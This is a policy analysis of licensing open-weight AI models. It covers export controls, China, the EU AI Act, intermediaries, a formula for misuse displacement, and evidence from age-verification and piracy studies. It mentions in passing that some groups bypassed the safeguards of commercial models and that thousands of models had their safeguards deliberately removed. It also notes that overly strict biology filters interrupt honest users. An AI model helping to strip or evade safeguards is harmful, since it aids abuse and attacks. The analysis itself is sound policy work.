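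Most of the AI industry sided with open weights in July 2026, when the Trump administration considered banning or limiting them. Nvidia organised an open letter opposing the idea. According to Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, OpenAI and Google signed it only after their absence had become news, and Anthropic, which had never published a model's weights, did not sign. Both camps had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to everyone who runs a model and Anthropic's paid models compete with free ones.

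Privacy is the hardest benefit of open-weight models to replace. A hospital can run an open-weight model in its own building, so patient records never reach an AI company, and a government ministry can do the same with confidential papers. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* recommends that European public bodies favour European open-weight models where these clearly reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but not where hosted models are materially better.

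Refusing to license an open-weight model would do less harm than this list suggests, because people could still download older ones. They would lose only the difference between the refused model and the best one still available. That difference may be small for a researcher studying how models refuse requests, but it could decide whether a start-up competing with the leading companies survives. Vetted access could preserve much of the research, and perhaps the hospital's privacy too, but it would do little to keep prices down.

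### Foreign publishers and export controls

Chinese developers are now the global default for open-weight models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). An American permission duty would not bind them. If the authority refused an American model that was weaker than one already available from Moonshot, American users would lose a domestic option, but attackers could still use the stronger Moonshot model. The duty would matter most if a leading American company wanted to publish a model well ahead of every foreign open-weight one. Such companies have a strong commercial reason not to, since they would be giving away what they sell. A permission duty would therefore mainly guard against rare events, such as a failing company publishing its best model or a leading one changing its strategy.

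Export controls have a similar limit. The June 2026 directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worked because Anthropic could switch off access. Once weights are public, there is no exporter to receive such an order, and American export regulations generally don't cover technology and software that developers have made freely available to everyone.

The Biden administration kept that exclusion in January 2025, when it wrote the first export controls on model weights. Its rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights. It also exempted hosted models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, because a foreign government would have no reason to steal a weaker model than it could download. Each stronger open-weight model would therefore have exempted more hosted models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration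 announced that it would rescind the rule.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if the government applies them at the right points. It could control unpublished weights, which a company can keep from foreign buyers and protect from theft, or the chips that developers use to train their next models. Neither control affects models that are already public, and chip controls may even encourage open releases. Webster points out that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve customers while also training new models. If they publish the weights, other people supply the chips to run them.

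### China's choice

Unlike an American authority, the Chinese government could stop Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek from publishing a model. Webster has no doubt that it has the means, legal or otherwise. He therefore infers that officials did not regard the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

Open releases have served China well. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and attract investors and staff to start-ups. They also undercut American companies' prices while the United States is trying to hold China back with chip controls.

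In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a final decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees, because Xi's next point was about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

Webster doubts the common prediction that China will close its models when dissidents begin using them against the Communist Party. Reaching a large Chinese audience requires platforms that check identities and monitor posts, so the authorities could probably trace a campaign whatever model had helped write it. He thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible trigger, though it had not been enough by August. In November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking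 simulated networks. If Beijing has a limit, it therefore seems to be above the level of capability at which Washington briefly barred all foreigners from a model.

A Chinese restriction on open-weight models would slow the spread of dangerous abilities more than any American licence, because the strongest open-weight models come from China. It would not affect models already released, and developers elsewhere might gradually release comparable ones. Other governments cannot count on China to impose a restriction, but they could raise the subject in negotiations. Evidence that an open-weight model threatens Chinese networks would probably persuade Beijing more than evidence that it threatens American ones.

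### The EU's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers but does not require them to get permission to publish a model. It also applies to foreign developers who make their models available in Europe. Open-weight models are partly exempt. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a draft of the code that companies can follow to show they comply, sets out which duties apply to which developers.

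| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with "systemic risk" | Other general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exempt | Applies | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Safety and security measures | Do not apply | Apply | Apply only with systemic risk |

The EU AI Act's exemption for open-weight models ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer also loses the exemption by charging for the model or restricting who may use it through a copyright licence. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, would lose the exemption for two reasons. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, and its terms require very large companies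 to ask for separate permission.

The threshold can miss models that matter for misuse. Researchers estimate training computation for a language model as roughly

6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where active parameters are those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Its successor V3.1 had a little more training and comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴, roughly a third of the threshold. Yet V3.1 answered nearly all the hazardous biology questions in SecureBio's test. The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, but it has to make the case for each one.

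Companies that modify a model seldom take on the developer's duties either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a business normally becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that would be over 10²⁴ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. The business must still obey the act's bans, including the new one on systems that produce CSAM, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover those bans.

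Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A withdrawal order would make the developer of an open-weight model remove it from its official page, but a recall would achieve very little because the developer can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. European law therefore works best before release, when a developer that wants European customers has a reason to test its model properly.

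### Download sites

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites, of which Hugging Face is the best known. A site's operators can see the file, its description, the uploader's account and the number of downloads. They can also require users to log in and share contact details before downloading a particular model. They cannot see what anyone does with the file afterwards.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, shows how much a site's operators can learn from this information. They analysed the public descriptions of models on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found almost 35,000 versions fine-tuned to imitate an identifiable person. Most were on Civitai, and users had downloaded the versions nearly 15 million times in total since November 2022. Of the versions found,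 96% targeted women, and the people imitated ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

The study does not count victims or offenders. One person may download many models, and some people use a celebrity's likeness for satire or harmless fan art. But many of the descriptions signalled that the model was for making sexual images without consent. Models meant for this broke the sites' own rules, and the sites could have found them from public information, as an outside team did.

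A licensing law could require a download site to keep records of uploaders, remove files at the licensing authority's request, and check a register before listing a model. The site could compare each upload's digital fingerprint with those of banned files, as companies already do with known abuse images. In the United States, Congress would have to create these duties, because a 1996 law generally protects websites from civil liability for what their users upload.

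A fingerprint identifies only one exact file, so people can get around it by publishing an altered version. They can also move to a less cooperative site. A site with millions of models could not check every upload by hand. A reasonable duty would focus on files whose descriptions advertise a prohibited use, since fewer people will find a model if they can't search for it by purpose.

### Cloud providers

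Cloud companies that rent out bare machines know who pays, which chips the customer uses and for how long, but usually not which model is running. Companies that run a model for the customer know which model it is and can inspect requests and answers, as far as their privacy promises allow.

An authority could order companies that host models to offer only licensed ones, install filters and close the accounts of people who misuse them. It could require companies that rent out chips to verify customers' identities and respond to official requests. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very powerful models. Someone who rented chips to run a finished model would have had to show identification but would not have triggered a report.

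Identity checks on customers who rent chips are more useful for tracing an attack than for preventing one. A hospital and a criminal group might each rent twenty chips for a large open-weight model, and their bills would look the same. But if investigators later trace an attack to a rented machine, the customer's record may lead them to a person.

Cloud companies also host the websites that sell access to models, including models that make abusive images. Of the 85 nudify websites that Indicator examined, 62 used hosting or content delivery from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 54 let visitors sign in with a Google account. Amazon, Cloudflare and Google could withdraw those services at little cost, though some of the sites would find a less careful host.

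### App stores

Apple and Google know who publishes each app and can test it before customers see it. They can also remove an app from one country's store, as Apple did in China with AI apps that lacked the required government filing. A licensing law could require every image generator to display a licence number, which the stores could check automatically.

Apple's and Google's app store rules already forbid sexual images made without consent, but the companies have enforced them poorly. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported finding 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Both companies removed many of them after the group flagged them. A rule would work better if it required the stores to search for such apps themselves and penalized them for failing to.

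App store reviewers often see only an app's buttons and menus, because the model runs on the developer's server. The developer can use a licensed model during the review and replace it the next day, so a store would need to retest popular image apps after approval. App stores don't review websites, and people can install Android apps and computer programs from outside the stores.

### Payment companies and Civitai

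A payment company sees the seller's legal name, bank account, line of business and sales. It does not see the pictures a customer makes, but it can demand evidence about how the seller prevents abuse. Since 2021, for example, Mastercard has required the banks of adult websites to confirm that the sites check the age and consent of the people shown. An authority could add a licence to the documents that banks collect from sellers.

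Pressure from payment companies can be a strong control, as Civitai's case showed in 2025. In April the site tightened its rules on sexual content to satisfy them, but in May its card processor cut it off anyway because the site refused to remove all AI-generated explicit material. Losing card payments threatened the whole business, and within days Civitai banned all models and images that depicted real people, citing new laws as well as the payment companies' demands. No government had ordered these changes. Civitai's rules had already forbidden sexual images of real people, but many models meant for making them had stayed on the site.

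Civitai kept operating, and customers who wanted explicit content could pay with gift cards or cryptocurrency, which is less convenient and probably put off some of them. Other users had saved the banned models. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that these users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, often under names that did not reveal the person depicted, and had built a separate index for finding them.

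If the Oxford count is a fair measure of what existed before the ban, about one in seven models reappeared on Hugging Face. Others may have moved to places that journalists did not find, and the most popular models were probably the most likely to survive. Even so, the ban made finding the models harder, since a newcomer in July could no longer find them by searching a well-known site for a woman's name.

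Payment companies can also block too much. In July 2025, after payment companies raised concerns, the game shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones that nobody had complained about. A bank earns little from any one small seller and risks a scandal if it keeps the wrong one, so it has reason to drop doubtful cases. A public register of licensed businesses would help honest sellers, because a bank could rely on the authority's decision instead of its own cautious judgment. A licensed seller should be able to appeal if a bank rejects it.

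### Business customers

A company that buys an AI product can ask which model it uses, and a large buyer can write the answer into the contract. A law could ban businesses from using unlicensed models, require them to record the models they run, and let inspectors see those records. Regulators could begin with banks and hospitals, which they already inspect. The government could also refuse to buy products built on unlicensed models, which would take much less enforcement than a general ban.

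Such a rule would mainly affect developers. It would do little about misuse by the customers themselves, since most businesses don't want to make weapons or abuse images. A Chinese company that hopes to earn money from American customers who first tried its free model would have a reason to submit the model for testing, because it could otherwise lose those customers. Webster suggests that open releases may be a path to revenue for these companies. A developer that releases models for prestige, or sells only at home, would have much less to lose.

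A ban on a model would often fail to stop companies from using it internally. An employee can download a model to a work computer without telling anyone, and a supplier can misstate which model is in its product, which the buyer usually can't detect from the answers. A ban would also hurt firms that chose an open-weight model for privacy or price. Masnick expects an attempt to keep Chinese models out of the United States to repeat the campaign against TikTok, relying on fear of China instead of evidence of harm. A licence that any developer could obtain by passing the same tests would be easier to defend than a ban based on nationality.

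### An image app and a user at home

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight image model, removes its restrictions and sells it as a photo-editing app. It has 40,000 subscribers who pay $10 a month. The law says that anyone who sells image generation must hold a deployer licence and use a licensed model, and this company has neither. The authority might catch it as follows:

1. The app store asks for a licence number. The company enters one that belongs to another business, and an automatic check finds that the names do not match. The store rejects the app.
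2. The company sells through its own website instead. A competitor that paid for a licence reports it, and an inspector buys a subscription.
3. The inspector's card payment leads to the company's bank, which holds its legal name and address.
4. The authority demands the company's cloud bills and a copy of the model, and confirms from the register that neither the company nor the model has a licence.
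5. It orders the company to stop selling and tells the payment company and the cloud provider to end their services.

Selling without a licence is itself the offence, so the inspector never has to prove what the app was for or make an illegal image with it. The company can return to the market by switching to a licensed model and applying for its own licence, as an honest business that had misunderstood the rule would do.

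A dishonest company might reopen with a foreign host and accept payment in cryptocurrency. Before the order it earned $400,000 a month. If a tenth of its customers follow, it will earn $40,000. With monthly costs of $60,000, it would lose money and probably close, even though the authority never reached the model or the new server. If it cut its costs to $20,000, which is possible with a small image model, it would survive as a smaller business. If the company had been abroad from the start, the authority might not be able to collect a fine, but it could still act through the domestic store and payment company.

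Now suppose a private user runs the same model on a gaming computer at home. This person sells nothing, so there is no app to review and no bank account to trace. The model fits on the computer's graphics card, so there is no cloud bill. The only business involved was the site where the user downloaded the model, perhaps two years ago, and it may have kept no record. The rule covers only commercial use, so the user has not broken it.

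Parliament or Congress could extend the rule to private use, but the authority would then have to find out what people run on their own computers. That would mean searching homes or installing monitoring software on everyone's machines, and nearly all the people affected would be hobbyists making lawful pictures. Criminal law is better suited to this user. Depending on the country, the police can act if the images are illegal to make or possess, or if the model itself is illegal to possess.

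Investigators still need a reason to look. If the user sells the images, the payments create a record. If the user posts them, the website's operator may recognise the victim or receive a complaint, and may hold the user's account details. If the user keeps everything at home, investigators have little to find unless somebody reports the user or the police seize the computer for another reason.

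## How much misuse a licence would prevent if open models remain available

A licence's overall effect depends on how much misuse happens on services the law can regulate, and on what people do when those services refuse them.

### Counting the attempts a licence prevents

Let *M* be the number of attempts at some kind of misuse that would succeed in a year without a licensing law. A share *s* of them uses models that the law would cover, and the required safeguards block a share *e* of those. Some of the blocked people then try unlicensed models, where a share *d* of the blocked attempts succeeds after all. The licence prevents

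*M* × *s* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

attempts. The table works through two cases with invented numbers, starting from 100 attempts in each.

| Illustrative case | *s* | *e* | *d* | Blocked at first | Succeed elsewhere | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most misuse is already on unlicensed models | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 27 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Most misuse is on licensed models | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 81 | 16.2 | 64.8 |

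The safeguards are equally good in both cases, but the licence prevents almost five times as much misuse when most of it is on licensed models. The share *s* accounts for most of the difference. Raising *s* alone from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the number of attempts prevented from 13.5 to 40.5, while lowering *d* alone from 0.5 to 0.2 increases it to 21.6. Improving the safeguards alone from 90% to 99% increases it to about 14.9. Changes in displacement matter more when it is close to 100%. Lowering *d* from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the number prevented, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds an eighth.

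The calculation credits the licence only with safeguards that companies would not have adopted anyway, because *M* excludes attempts that voluntary safeguards would stop. In SecureBio's biology test, GPT-5.5 answered 32.8% of the hazardous questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 3.6%. If a licence had required GPT-5.5 to match Sonnet, it would have blocked 89% of the answers GPT-5.5 gave, so *e* would be 0.89. The same requirement would have changed nothing for Sonnet.

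Displacement also depends on two things, the share of blocked people who switch to an unlicensed model and the share of those who succeed with it. If 80% switch and half of those succeed, *d* is 0.4. For abuse images, an old open-weight image model is good enough, so *d* depends almost entirely on whether people bother to switch. For weapons, open-weight models lag behind hosted ones, which can keep *d* lower for some months.

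### What anyone knows about the inputs

The evidence is best for *e*, because testers can attack a model and count its failures, although few public tests imitate a persistent attacker. The evidence for *s* is fragmentary and mostly about cyberattacks. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Lawfare describes a hacker who used two hosted models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Google reports that Xanthorox, an underground service, claimed to offer an independent model but relied on commercial models whose safeguards it had bypassed.

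So *s* is well above zero for cyberattacks, since some serious criminals choose hosted models even though they could download others. But these examples can't be turned into a percentage, because nobody can count the misuse that happens on private machines. Published cases will tend to overstate the role of hosted models, where companies can detect and count some of the misuse. Nobody has measured each kind of model's share of CSAM either.

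OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a covert campaign that apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister soon afterwards. About two weeks after the refusal, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The wider operation had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models on its own machines, but it is unclear whether one of those models or a person wrote the plan. The campaign had little visible effect, and some of its videos got fewer than ten views.

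In August 2026, researchers from Google and Accenture said that criminal and state-backed groups were turning to open-weight models to avoid the restrictions on hosted ones, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed. That count doesn't measure how many blocked users seek out such models. The best evidence on that comes from restrictions on other online services.

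### What people did when other services closed

American age-verification laws are the closest match to the formula. Since 2023, 25 states have required pornography websites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked access from most of those states, while its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people to compare viewing in states that had just lost Pornhub with viewing in states that still had it.

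Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading sites, about 50 were on sites that never complied. Another 30 continued on the restricted sites, which the researchers believe was mainly because viewers used a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location. Ten hours moved to sites that ignored the law, and ten stopped. In the formula, *s* is 0.5. The restrictions stopped 20 of the 50 hours they covered, so *e* is 0.4, and half of those 20 hours moved elsewhere, so *d* is 0.5. Multiplying the three gives 0.1, or the ten hours in 100 that stopped.

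The figures cover only adults, mostly on desktop computers, and leave out private browsing windows. They are also an imperfect guide to AI misuse. Switching to another pornography site should be easier than switching to a downloaded model, which has to be set up. On the other hand, these viewers were doing something legal and often had only a mild preference for one site over another, while someone set on making an illegal image may work harder to get it. A VPN would also be less useful for getting around a model licence if the company kept the same safeguards in every country.

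Research on film piracy suggests that restricting many services at once is much more effective than restricting one. British internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all. After the single block, users moved to other pirate sites or used VPNs. After each of the larger rounds, total piracy fell, and affected users' visits to legal subscription services rose by 7% to 12%.

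Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of finding another site that works and is safe. A licence that covered most image services and the app stores that list them would create a similar difficulty, while one that covered only the market leader might create very little. Closing a single site can sometimes help, though. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025), a study of 2,557 people, found that after Brazilian police shut the country's most popular pirate streaming site in 2015, affected users made 20% more visits to similar sites but also 6% more visits to Netflix. The film industry helps fund the research programme behind that study.

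Piracy is a poor guide to *d* in one respect, because people blocked from pirating a film can pay for a legal copy. Abuse images and weapon recipes have no legal version, so a blocked offender can only switch to another model, try something else or give up.

Displacement was much higher on darknet markets, hidden websites that mostly sell drugs. ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues examined 24 sudden closures in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), using records of 133 million Bitcoin transactions. Five days after a typical closure, 85% of the regular users they expected to be active were trading on another market. Total sales recovered within nine days on average. People who moved had a median trading volume about ten times that of people who did not.

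That is a reasonable comparison for organised criminals, who already break the law and know how to use hidden services, but a bad one for a teenager who tries a button on a social network. The 85% figure also leaves out occasional users, and about 38% of all users in the data made only one transaction. If *d* were 0.85 in the case where most misuse is on unlicensed models, the licence would prevent about four attempts in 100 instead of 13.5.

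### When a single success is a catastrophe

Every abuse image that a licence prevents spares someone harm, even if thousands of others remain. With a weapon that could kill 100,000 people, the main concern is the chance that anyone succeeds at all. If *n* people try, and each has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

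1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a probability *p* of 0.001 of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is then about 9.5% with 100 attempts and about 4.9% with 50. If a success would kill 100,000 people, halving the attempts would save about 4,600 lives on average, which would justify a considerable regulatory burden.

The remaining yearly risk is still about one in 20. Over ten years, the chance of at least one success would be 39% with 50 attempts every year and 63% with 100. To bring the yearly risk below 1%, a licence would have to cut the attempts from 100 to about ten. If it prevented only 13.5 of them, as in the less favourable case, the yearly risk would fall only from 9.5% to 8.3%.

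People a model refuses to help may also carry on without AI. A licence would then lower their chance of success but not the number of attempts. When *p* is this small, halving each person's chance has almost exactly the same effect as halving the number of attempts.

The formula is too optimistic about licensing if the most capable attackers are also the most likely to switch, as they were on the darknet markets. For example, if 99 of the 100 attackers have a 0.1% chance each and the last is a skilled group with a 5% chance, the total risk is about 14%. If a licence stops 50 of the beginners while the skilled group uses an open-weight model, the number of attackers halves but the risk falls by only about a third, to 9.5%.

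No one knows the real values of *n* and *p*, so experts have estimated the overall risk by judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

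In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, specialists thought that three measures together could bring the risk back close to its original level: compulsory screening of DNA orders and customers, safeguards against bypasses, and a rule that frontier models must keep their weights private. A licence for hosted models would provide only the safeguards. The forecast therefore supports licensing as part of a package, but it assumes that people cannot turn to open-weight frontier models instead.

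These are opinions, and the link from AI help to attacks is especially uncertain. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to only double if a future laboratory trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. If they are right, a licence that blocked most of the AI help would reduce the chance of an attack by a smaller proportion than it reduced the help.

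### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The standard method for deciding how much danger open-weight models add is the marginal-risk framework. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extra risk of deliberate misuse beyond what people could do with closed models or older technology, such as a web search. Their framework has six steps:

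1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies did not show that open-weight models had increased the danger, though they were not necessarily wrong.

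Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two examples themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable. Someone could adapt an open-weight model to imitate a particular person, and people without technical skill could then use the adapted model far more easily than ordinary photo-editing software. They thought it was infeasible to stop the spread of the general image models, but feasible and justified to act against the specialised ones.

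The conclusion about cybersecurity is out of date. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. Since then, open-weight models have carried out complete attacks on simulated corporate networks and turned published security fixes into working attacks. The conclusion about images has held up well.

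The result of a marginal-risk analysis depends heavily on what the analyst compares the model with. A comparison with existing open-weight models, like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss, can make each release look harmless while the total risk grows. A legislature deciding whether to regulate open releases in general needs to compare the combined risk of all of them with the risk in a world that has none.

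Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Their framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether a developer should publish. It also cannot account for misuse that nobody has thought of yet, which is a serious gap when a release cannot be undone.

Their general approach quickly won support. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a high-level consensus that governments should judge openness by its marginal risk. Progress in measuring that risk has been slower. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still called it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) found that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the alternatives. It added that a comparison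 at release cannot establish how much harm a model will do later, because users may fine-tune it in ways that weaken its safeguards.

### Does escape make licensing pointless?

According to the formula, a licence prevents no misuse only if none takes place on licensed models, the safeguards add nothing, or every blocked attempt succeeds elsewhere. None of these is true of misuse in general. The Grok episode happened on a hosted service, years after free image models became available. Pornography viewing fell by about a tenth even though half of it took place on sites that ignored the law, VPNs were easy to get and viewers faced no penalty.

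The claim is nearly right for some groups. Offenders who already make abuse images with their own copy of a model are outside the formula's share *s*, and much the same is true of a government that runs open-weight models on its own machines. Critics are wrong to treat these users as typical of everyone who misuses AI. The marginal-risk framework helps here because its first step is to identify the attacker.

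Even a licence that prevented only four in 100 attempts at misuse might be worthwhile if it also made companies secure their weights against theft, but it would be hard to defend if it kept thousands of scientists from useful work.

### Does escape matter only for determined users?

A more moderate view is that licensing will stop casual misuse and only determined people will switch to unlicensed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) partly supports this view, noting that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, while highly motivated attackers remain a concern. The darknet data also fit this view, since the people who moved were much more active than those who stopped.

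But ordinary people also get round restrictions when it is easy. Adults in the age-verification study still spent 60% as much time on restricted sites as before, probably by using VPNs. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that when Italy restricted ChatGPT in 2023, searches for VPNs rose, as did the use of connections designed to evade blocking. Those users were trying to get back to the same hosted model, not moving to open-weight models, but the study still shows how quickly some people will learn a new tool to keep using AI.

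Heavy users do not always persist either. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Effectiveness of Site Blocking as an Anti-Piracy Strategy* reports that blocking piracy sites in Britain increased visits to paid streaming services by 3.5% among the lightest users of the blocked sites and by 23.6% among the heaviest. The heaviest users had lost the most, and they had a good legal alternative.

How easy it is to switch therefore matters as much as how determined someone is. A person does not need to know how to alter a model if others have already published thousands of altered copies, or if a website will run one for a monthly fee. Duties on intermediaries would lower *d* by making switching harder, without changing anyone's motives.

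The moderate view is also less reassuring about weapons than about images. A licence that stops nine out of ten people from making fake nude pictures would remove most of the harm, but if it stops the same share of would-be bioterrorists, the one it misses may be the one most likely to succeed.

### Could licensing make misuse worse?

Some critics argue that restrictions would push ordinary users towards models without safeguards, where no company can notice warning signs or close an account. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to open-weight models may undermine safety. It points out that fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards of hosted models, so restricting open weights would not remove that weakness. However, a hosting company can refuse to do the fine-tuning.

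The strongest evidence that restricting a legal supply can backfire comes from painkillers. In October 2014, the US government made medicines containing the opioid hydrocodone harder to prescribe. Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, tracked sales on 31 darknet markets before and after the change. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7% of drug sales by American sellers on those markets, compared with the 6.7% their model predicted without the change. They found no similar increase for other prescription drugs or for sellers outside the United States. Buyers also moved towards stronger drugs, with fentanyl going from the least purchased of four common opioids to the second most purchased.

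The researchers could not rule out other causes, and they measured shares of darknet sales rather than total opioid use. Legal prescriptions for the restricted medicines fell by about a quarter over a similar period, so total use may still have fallen. The comparison with AI is also loose. Many opioid users were dependent or in pain and could not easily stop, while someone whose chatbot refuses a question can usually rephrase it, ask another licensed company or give up. The closest AI equivalent to those users is probably a biologist who keeps running into a filter during ordinary work.

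The formula leaves out this harm. Suppose strict safeguards drive 10,000 ordinary users to models that have none, and one in 1,000 of them then does something harmful that the licensed service would have stopped. Those ten extra incidents would offset most of the 13.5 prevented in the less favourable case, but less than a sixth of the 64.8 prevented in the more favourable one. These numbers are also invented, and no published study has measured how many people leave hosted models because of refusals or what they do afterwards.

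Most people who leave would probably choose a mainstream open-weight model, which still has some trained refusals, and keep using it for harmless things. In the age-verification study, viewers who lost Pornhub moved to its large rivals, and the researchers saw no meaningful shift to obscure sites. A licence is therefore unlikely to do more harm than good if its safeguards rarely interrupt honest users. The risk grows if the safeguards interrupt them often, as some biology filters have. To watch for this, an authority could survey people whom licensed services had refused and ask which model they used next. It could also use the answers to make its first real estimate of *d*, at least for people willing to answer.
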